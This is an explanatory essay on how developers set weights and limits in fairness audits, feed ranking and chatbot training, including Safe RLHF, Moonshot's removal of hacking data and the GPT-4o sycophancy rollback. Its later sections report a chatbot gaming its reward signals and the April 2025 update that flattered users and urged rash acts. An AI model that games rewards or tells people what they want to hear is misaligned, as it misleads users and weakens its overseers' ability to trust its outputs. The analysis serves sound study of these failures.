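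Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness measures should never be constraints for a model to satisfy. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, regards them as at best diagnostics that can warn that an institution is discriminating. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, people could still ask whether a court should detain anyone for a crime they have not committed. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether the software can identify good employees. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

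Narayanan is right that meeting a fairness limit does not make a tool useful or its purpose legitimate. For example, a lottery would give every group equal approval rates. But a bank with good reasons to use a model still has to decide how large a gap between groups' approval rates to accept, whether or not it writes down a limit. A stated limit gives people something definite to argue about, and Narayanan agrees that how strongly to intervene is a question of values they have to settle politically.

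### Limits in the training of language models

Chatbot developers face a similar choice between penalties and limits. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they would prefer. Developers then use its scores as the reward when training the chatbot. Since the reward model only approximates people's judgement, the chatbot can learn to get high scores with replies that people would not like.

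To reduce that risk, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the standard objective, which in words is

maximise: average reward − β × drift

The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each reply, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the new model than under the starting model, then averages over the new model's replies. The drift is zero if the model hasn't changed. The developer chooses β, a fixed weight like c in the lending example.

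The best model for this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives two replies equally often, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. The trained model gives the higher-scoring reply 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 98 per cent of the time with β = 0.25. A large β therefore preserves the starting model's tendencies, including any harmful ones.

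*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate limit on harm. Until then, developers who wanted a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless had often asked people for one overall preference, or combined several scores with weights set by hand. But the more helpful reply can also be the more harmful one, as with a detailed answer to a question about how to become a serial killer. Dai and colleagues asked paid workers to judge helpfulness and harm separately, using a list of 14 categories of harm. The workers agreed with one another more often this way (69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (62 per cent).

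The team used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm. They then maximised the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, with a multiplier that rose when the chatbot exceeded the limit. They compared this method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the two moderate weights did worse than the multiplier. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies to the test questions fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Some of that improvement probably came from the new harmful prompts that the team collected between rounds.

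Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to be harmless, but found that hard to enforce, so they limited average harmfulness instead. The average can be low even if a few replies are very harmful. The cost model also makes mistakes. The version the team used for evaluation correctly classified about 86 per cent of replies as safe or unsafe.

Suppose that in the two-reply example β is 1, and the higher-scoring reply is harmful and has a cost of 1, while the other has a cost of 0. Chittepu and colleagues' formula replaces the reward with reward − λ × cost. Without a limit (λ = 0), the chatbot gives the harmful reply 73 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent takes a λ of about 3.2, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 5.6. No value of λ brings it to zero. Chittepu and colleagues call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness", and it rises as the limit gets stricter, as the price of a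 smaller gap did for the bank.

The paper's own method applies the limit without retraining the chatbot. The developer uses a small set of sample questions to find λ. The chatbot then drafts several replies to each real question, and the software picks the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. This method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than other methods that leave the model unchanged, and nearly as well as methods that retrain it. A developer who wants a stricter limit only needs a new λ. The limit still applies to the average, though, and λ may be wrong if real users ask different questions from those in the sample.

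In 2025 and 2026, Chittepu and collaborators also published one method that requires high confidence that the limit holds and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, so researchers have not settled on the adjustable multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the user set the limit, but its experiment used a model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

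That experiment took its reward and cost models from the *Safe RLHF* project. The user could choose how much harm to allow, but *Safe RLHF*'s workers and 14 categories had already largely determined what counted as harm. Developers also give chatbots written rules, which outsiders can read and criticise much more easily than a cost model.

### A limit imposed through the data

These limits are less useful when a developer publishes a model's *weights* (its trained parameters). Anyone can then download the model, and the developer can't recall it. Further training may undo the refusals the developer trained into it. One alternative is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

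The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that the model steadily improved at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public release it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

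Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test, in which the model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each task. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, so the failure rate doubled. Even with the limit, the new release was much better at hacking than the company's previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

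Removing data has worked better in some studies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered a model's training data to remove biology text that could help someone make weapons. The model's general abilities did not suffer, and it resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the usual safeguard for biology models. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The paper also cites an experiment on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which the larger the model was, the more filtering reduced its ability in the removed subject.

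Moonshot's removal did less, probably for two reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with more training on top, so the new model probably kept what K3 had already learned about security. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A company can remove descriptions of a virus without making its model worse at most other things, but a model sold for programming has to be able to find bugs.

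Developers can go further than filtering a subject out of the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models to be bad at a subject while they learned everything else, using medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring the missing knowledge took more than 20 times as much training text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to learn from, though this trade-off improved as models got larger.

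Removing data gives less precise control than a multiplier. Moonshot could decide which material to remove, but it learned how much hacking ability was left only by testing the finished model, and changing that level would have required more training. The removal may also make the model less useful to defenders, since a company can use the same skills as an attacker to find a flaw first. Moonshot itself argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

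The company did state a limit in words. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot judged that K3.1 Pro met this aim because it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a reasonable way to avoid giving attackers something new, but the limit rises as closed models improve. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability. If hacking ability follows a similar path, Moonshot could release a considerably more dangerous model next year and still stay within its limit.

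## Combining several goals by weights in feeds and chatbots

A social media feed has several goals at once. The company wants people to like posts, discuss them and pass them on, and it would rather nobody blocked the author. It could set a limit for each goal, as the bank did for its approval gap, but feeds usually trade the goals off against one another. Engineers score each post on every goal, multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

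total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed. As with the costs of errors, only the ratios between the weights matter. If a comment has a weight of 30 and a like a weight of 1, one comment counts as much as 30 likes.

In this invented example, a like is worth 1 point and an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", is worth 5.

| | Post A | Post B |
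|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 0 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 2 | 6 |
| Total if a significant comment counts 30 | 160 | **250** |
| Total if a significant comment counts 5 | **110** | 100 |

With a weight of w on comments, A has 100 + 2w points and B has 70 + 6w, so they tie at w = 7.5. Cutting the weight from 30 to 10 would leave B ahead, but cutting it from 8 to 7 would put A ahead. A real feed chooses among hundreds or thousands of posts, and many pairs tie at different weights, so even a small change in weight is likely to reorder some of them. The weight at which two posts tie also depends on the other weights. If reactions had a weight of zero, A and B would tie at w = 20 instead of 7.5.

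### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook adopted the weights that put post B first (1, 5 and 30). Outsiders know a good deal about that decision because Hagey and Horwitz described the company's internal memos in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, 2021).

Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that the amount of video and other professional content was probably part of the problem.

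In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and predicted that users would spend less time on Facebook. Memos and training videos for staff also cited the fall in engagement as a reason for the change. In one video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" to users and added that people would "probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

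The two reasons were compatible, so the concern for well-being may have been sincere. Facebook chose a count of activity called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI, as a proxy for well-being. A like earned 1 point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment, a message or a fuller reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers, and arranged the feed to encourage as much of this activity as possible.

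According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of Washington Post reporting, Facebook gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like because choosing an emoji took an extra step, which Facebook took as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. An employee asked whether this would lead to more controversial posts than agreeable ones, since people also react strongly to things they hate.

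The change worked in business terms. Tests in August 2018 showed that people were spending less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many of the users data scientists surveyed that summer thought their feeds had got worse.

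That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were now spreading furthest. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled to find readers. An angry comment could apparently earn as many points as a friendly one. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists a later internal plan to stop counting bullying comments and clickbait towards MSI, which suggests that Facebook had counted them until then.

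Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

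Some of this evidence is weak. Peretti's business depended on traffic from Facebook, and BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. Parties may also want to blame an algorithm for their own tactics. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise came in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan separatism, which could explain it. Facebook's own tests are better evidence, because the company changed the formula and measured what happened.

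One set of tests concerned *downstream MSI*, the part of the formula that ranked a post higher if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Reducing this part for posts about civic issues and health slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other topics. According to Stepanov's memo of April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't think Facebook could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," Stepanov wrote. Facebook had introduced MSI to make the feed better for people, but managers were now treating it as a constraint on any fix to the feed.

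Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. When the company finally set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and according to one document they were as active as before. Stepanov's proposal might have reduced activity more, since it would have affected comments and reshares on every subject.

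Facebook also tried to push individual posts down by cutting their scores, in some cases by half. In the example above, halving post B's score from 250 to 125 would put it below post A. But a few real posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

Facebook rejected the Journal's account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) replied to the newspaper's whole series on the company's behalf, without mentioning MSI. He denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some proposed fixes have trade-offs worse than the problem. Andy Stone, a spokesman, told the Journal that some political divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw ranking, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the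 company had a team to limit the damage.

Clegg is right that a company can't adopt every fix its researchers suggest, but someone has to decide what counts as a drawback. In the decision Stepanov described, the drawback was lost MSI, and it was doubtful whether MSI reflected value to users. Facebook later moved some way towards its critics' position. In August 2021 it announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

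### Engagement and what users say they want

People use ranked feeds more than chronological ones. In a 2018 presentation published by Cameron and colleagues, a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", and reported that usage drops at once wherever the company turns ranking off. In Twitter's internal tests, people also spent more time on the ranked feed. These results show what people do, which economists call *revealed preferences*, and this may differ from their *stated preferences*, or what they say they want when asked.

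Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the engagement ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, described how it made them feel and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

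The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers about the chronological tweets varied.

| What participants reported | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
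| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Participants in the study slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. But the political tweets that the ranking picked were angrier than those in the chronological feed, and participants valued them less. A company that looked only at time spent would not discover this.

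Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and fewer tweets came from people on that side. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed with less from their opponents.

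The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the participant's own side. The tie-break also added a goal that the participants had not asked for, so anyone adopting it would have to justify it on other grounds.

The study has clear limits. The third feed was drawn from a pool of only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could search far more widely for polite tweets from the other side. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The study also measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time. Milli and colleagues cite a larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other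 party over periods of up to three months. That experiment could not measure whether ranking changes what people post, which the Polish party said had happened.

Platforms could add stated preferences to the sum as one more score. They have little data on these preferences, because most people rarely answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, whereas every visit produces data on clicks and viewing time. Even with enough answers, the company would still have to decide how much weight to give a survey answer relative to a like.

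### What X's published code shows

X has disclosed more about its weights than most platforms. It published large parts of its ranking code in March 2023, updated it in 2025 and released a new system in January 2026. According to the notes to the new code (X, 2026), a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a post, including liking it, replying, lingering on it, following the author and reporting the post. The post's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by its weight. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to annoy the user ranks lower. The software then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

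The notes also state that X has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That describes how the model learns what interests each user, but people still have to decide what each action is worth. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) likewise distinguish predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement.

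In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes. A reply that the post's author then engaged with was worth 150 likes. X's January 2026 release gave the formula without the numbers, as PPC Land (2026) pointed out. When X published weights in August 2026, it had cut the weight of a reply to 5.0. This invented example shows what such a cut can do if the other two weights stay the same.

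| | Post C | Post D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of a retweet | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.2% | 1% |
| Score if a reply counts 13.5 | 0.097 | **0.150** |
| Score if a reply counts 5.0 | **0.080** | 0.065 |

Post D, which starts more conversations, ranks above the other post under the old weight and below it under the new one. Users could not tell from these two posts whether the model had changed its predictions or a manager had changed the weight. Because the weights are public, a researcher can at least ask X why it now gives replies so much less weight.

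An outsider would need more than the numbers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined about 615,000 lines of X's older code, as updated in 2025. They worked back from the finished feed, tracing each decision to its source, and 13 times had to stop at a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For example, the code by default multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it, but X can override that number with a setting that outsiders can't see.

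Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings in old code that the 2025 system no longer ran, so a reader could easily have studied a rule that had no effect on feeds. Outsiders generally cannot confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs. The newer release has been easier to try out since May 2026, when X added a miniature version of its model, but the miniature may not rank posts as the full model does.

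Li and Gao used the 2023 code to test whether better weights would slow the spread of misinformation. They rebuilt the algorithm, adjusted the simulation to match a collection of tweets about the 2024 American election and compared scoring formulas. They classed tweets as low-credibility by the websites they linked to. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of engagement with low-credibility tweets and 46.4 per cent with high-credibility ones, while one-click reactions made up a larger share for low-credibility tweets.

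Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two kinds of tweet, and sometimes widened it. Li and Gao attribute this to the weighted sum, in which enough likes can make up for any shortage of replies. They propose a gate that scales down a tweet's score unless the model predicts a minimum of replies and quotations, which they treat as thoughtful responses. If X used a gate that halved the score of any post with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply, post C would fall from 0.080 to 0.040 and post D would lead again. In the simulation, a gate of this kind moved exposure away from low-credibility tweets without reducing overall engagement.

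The result is promising and the change would be easy to make, but the users were simulated. The result also depends on replies being thoughtful. When Facebook gave comments the largest weight, it got more outrage. Li and Gao measured the credibility of sources, not the anger in the replies, so a gate could reduce links to unreliable websites and still favour posts that start fights.

### Adding up reward signals for a chatbot

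A feed uses its totals to choose among posts already written. When developers train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, the totals change what the chatbot writes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind the company's reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. It adds that the signals and "their relative weighting" shape the behaviour that training produces.

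Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to assess a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and quality has the rest, 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

They are equal when 0.8w = 0.3, so the flattering answer wins once approval has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight.

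| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | **0.72** | 0.58 |
| 30% | **0.68** | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.64 | **0.66** |
| 50% | 0.60 | **0.70** |

Changing the weights affects a trained chatbot more gradually than a feed, because training usually penalises drift from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β, the weight on drift, is 0.02. If approval gets 30 per cent of the weight, the trained chatbot gives the candid answer 95 per cent of the time. If approval gets 40 per cent, that falls to 27 per cent of the time. A developer could easily regard this change in weight as a minor adjustment.

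Adding a new signal can also shift the balance, even if the existing weights stay the same. Suppose the developer starts with 0.7 on quality and 0.3 on approval, so that the candid answer wins, and then adds a signal from the thumbs-up button with a weight of 0.2. If the button favours the same answers as the approval score, the candid answer totals 0.76 and the flattering one 0.80. Quality still has a weight of 0.7, but its share of the total weight has dropped from 70 to 58 per cent. OpenAI believes something like this contributed to the flattery in its GPT-4o update of April 2025, when a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

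The spread of the scores also matters. If the people or models grading quality avoid extreme marks, the candid answer might still get 0.8 while the flattering one gets 0.65 instead of 0.5. The tipping point then falls from 37.5 per cent to about 23 per cent. A team that compares only the weights would think quality was as well protected as before.

User approval is hard to dismiss as a goal, since people use a chatbot because they find it helpful, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is also closer to a stated preference than a click on an angry post. But people rate an answer right after reading it. Someone who likes hearing that their plan is brilliant may change their mind after losing money on it, when the rating is already in the training data.

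A developer who wants approval to count without outweighing everything else can require a minimum quality score, much as Li and Gao's gate sets a minimum for feeds. If an answer must score at least 0.6 on quality before its approval counts, the flattering answer gains nothing from its popularity. The developer must choose the minimum, though, and if the quality scores are unreliable, that minimum may exclude good answers too.

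### Written rules behind the scores

People who grade answers need a standard for what a good answer is, and OpenAI publishes its standard in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

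OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against the opposite fault, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and acts on that. In the Spec's example, a user may come to regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this and help the user think it over, but the user decides whether to send it.

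Such a passage influences training only if it affects the scores. The developer can have people or another model grade how well each answer follows the rules, and add that grade as a third signal. Suppose the candid answer about the business plan gets 0.9 for following the rules and the flattering one gets 0.2. If quality and approval have equal weights and the rules have none, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. If the rules get a fifth of the weight and the other two signals share the rest equally, the candid answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60. The rules need more than 12.5 per cent of the weight to change the result. With less than that, training still rewards the flattering answer despite the written rule against flattery.

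The Spec resolves some conflicts by rank rather than by a weighted sum. Only OpenAI can issue instructions at the top level, called root. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context can override the guidelines below those, which are weak defaults. No amount of user approval can outweigh a root-level rule, so a developer who trains on a weighted sum has to enforce such rules separately.

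Outsiders can easily notice a change of rank, as they can a change to a stated limit. In the October revision, OpenAI moved one principle from root to user level, the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. The published list of changes records the move, and Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was able to object to it.

The five values can still conflict within a level, and Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several values support the same answer. A reader or a model can't learn from such examples what to do when honesty and care conflict. A grader then has to decide how to weigh the values in a hard case, and two graders may weigh them differently.

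Anthropic calls its comparable document for its model Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. OpenAI removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. It counted them as style guidance, but Mowshowitz considers them far more than that. Rules are probably easier for graders to apply. Graders can check fairly easily whether an answer revealed somebody's private information, but would find it harder to agree on whether a person of good character would have given that answer. A description of character may still help in a case that no rule covers.

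Both documents describe what a company intends, but they don't show whether training makes a model follow them. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It has asked the public where they disagree with how it balances the values, which is more than most platforms have done for their feeds. But X has been more open than OpenAI about the weights. Anyone can look up the weight X says it gives a reply, while OpenAI's account of its reward signals doesn't include how much user approval counts.

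## Testing the system and deciding to release it

When training ends, the developer has a version of the system that scores well on the measures its staff chose. After a round of tests, managers usually decide whether it is good enough to release. They or their colleagues have also chosen what to test and which results can stop a launch.

### What developers test

OpenAI described its routine for updating ChatGPT in May 2025. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an essay about one of those updates, calls the methods standard practice. There are four main kinds of test:

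- *Offline tests* put fixed sets of questions to the model before any user sees it. OpenAI's cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the company treats the results as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.
- In *expert trials*, experienced staff spend time talking to the model. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks" and relies on them to catch problems that the other tests miss.
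- *Safety tests* look at whether the model would help someone do harm, and at how it answers questions about subjects such as suicide. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks for abilities that would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.
- *A/B tests* give the new version to a small number of users. OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer and how they use the product.

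The A/B test comes after the safety checks because it exposes real people to the new version.

A developer's tests may have little to do with the work of an organisation that buys its model. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, argue that many deployers have no testing staff and fall back on whatever scores are available. These scores look rigorous but may be a weak guide to where the system will fail. In their example, a public rail operator wants software that ranks job applicants. Its managers need to know whether the software saves staff time or creates extra work, whether staff will rely on it too much, and who will be blamed for a bad hire. Holmes and colleagues suggest asking the people involved what matters to them before choosing any measure, including people who stand to lose from the choice. This takes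 longer than reading a supplier's table of scores, but managers can't answer those questions from the table.

### Which results can stop a launch

Some tests are *blocking*, meaning that the developer doesn't release the model if it fails one. A blocking test works like a hard limit in training, because good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure. Managers weigh the other results together, so several good ones can outweigh a bad one.

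In spring 2025, the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used those results more to track its overall progress. A model could therefore be blocked for helping an attacker but still be released if it misled ordinary users a little more often and people liked it. There is a case for that order of priorities, since help with a biological weapon could do far more damage than a wrong answer about a recipe. But the company had to judge for itself which harms matter most, because test results don't settle that question.

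Making every test blocking would not work either. Suppose each test wrongly fails a sound model 5 per cent of the time, and that these errors are independent. With 20 blocking tests, the chance that a sound model fails at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

With 100 tests, the chance that a sound model fails at least one is over 99 per cent, and Lambert estimates that OpenAI checks on the order of hundreds of signals before a release. Real tests overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but a developer still has to let only a few tests block a release or set the pass marks low enough for sound models to get through. Lower pass marks also let more bad models through.

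The rule for setting a decision threshold applies here too. Holding back a sound update is a false alarm, and releasing a harmful one is a miss. If a harmful release is nine times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should hold an update back whenever the chance that it is harmful exceeds 10 per cent, even without proof of harm. A developer that can withdraw an update quickly may reasonably accept a higher chance because a mistake will do less damage, though withdrawing a chatbot doesn't undo the advice it has already given.

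### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, the company tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and newer data.

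One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It helped weaken the main reward signal, which OpenAI thinks had kept *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) in check. Lambert thinks the ratings were probably too easy for the model to exploit, because a model trained on several rewards tends to optimize the simplest one. Lambert also reports a suggestion that sycophancy arises when the same person asks the question and grades the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up.

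Testing each change separately could not have found a fault that appeared only when the changes were combined. Testing every combination is impractical, because 20 changes can be combined in more than a million ways. OpenAI did test the finished update, but its tests didn't cover everything.

| Test | Could it block the launch? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Weighed with other results | Generally good |
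| Expert trials | Weighed with other results | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Safety tests, mostly on malicious use | Yes | Did not stop the launch |
| A/B test | Weighed with other results | Users seemed to like the model |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed | None |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec already discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

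OpenAI's managers then had to decide whether a few testers' misgivings were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. They chose to release it, and the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

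OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It had not announced the update in advance because it expected users to find the change subtle. It also admitted it had paid too little attention to how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### Why good scores outweighed the testers

An average can hide this kind of fault. Suppose the new version raises approval by 2 percentage points in 99 per cent of conversations, but lowers it by 50 points in the other 1 per cent, where people are in distress or about to do something rash. Average approval still rises by about 1.5 points (0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 50), so the A/B test looks like a success. The real test was probably less informative than this example, because people often approve of flattery when they receive it.

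Lambert also points to professional habit. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so relying on a gut feeling seems risky to them, and they can mistake a long list of measures for a complete one. Lambert adds that staff at AI companies often use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so they may not see what an average user sees. The chatbot's memory makes this worse. OpenAI found that memory sometimes increased sycophancy, and to test for that, the company would have to invent histories for many kinds of user.

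How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often testers are uneasy about models that turn out fine. Lambert notes that odd models are common and that it is hard to work out what is wrong with them. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers sense something wrong with 80 per cent of faulty updates and 30 per cent of sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10 to about 23 per cent, above the 10 per cent at which the developer in the earlier example should wait. If they were uneasy about 80 per cent of sound updates too, the chance would stay at 10 per cent and their doubts would carry no information. A developer could measure how informative the doubts are by recording them before every launch and later checking them against how the model turned out, and could then weigh that figure alongside its others.

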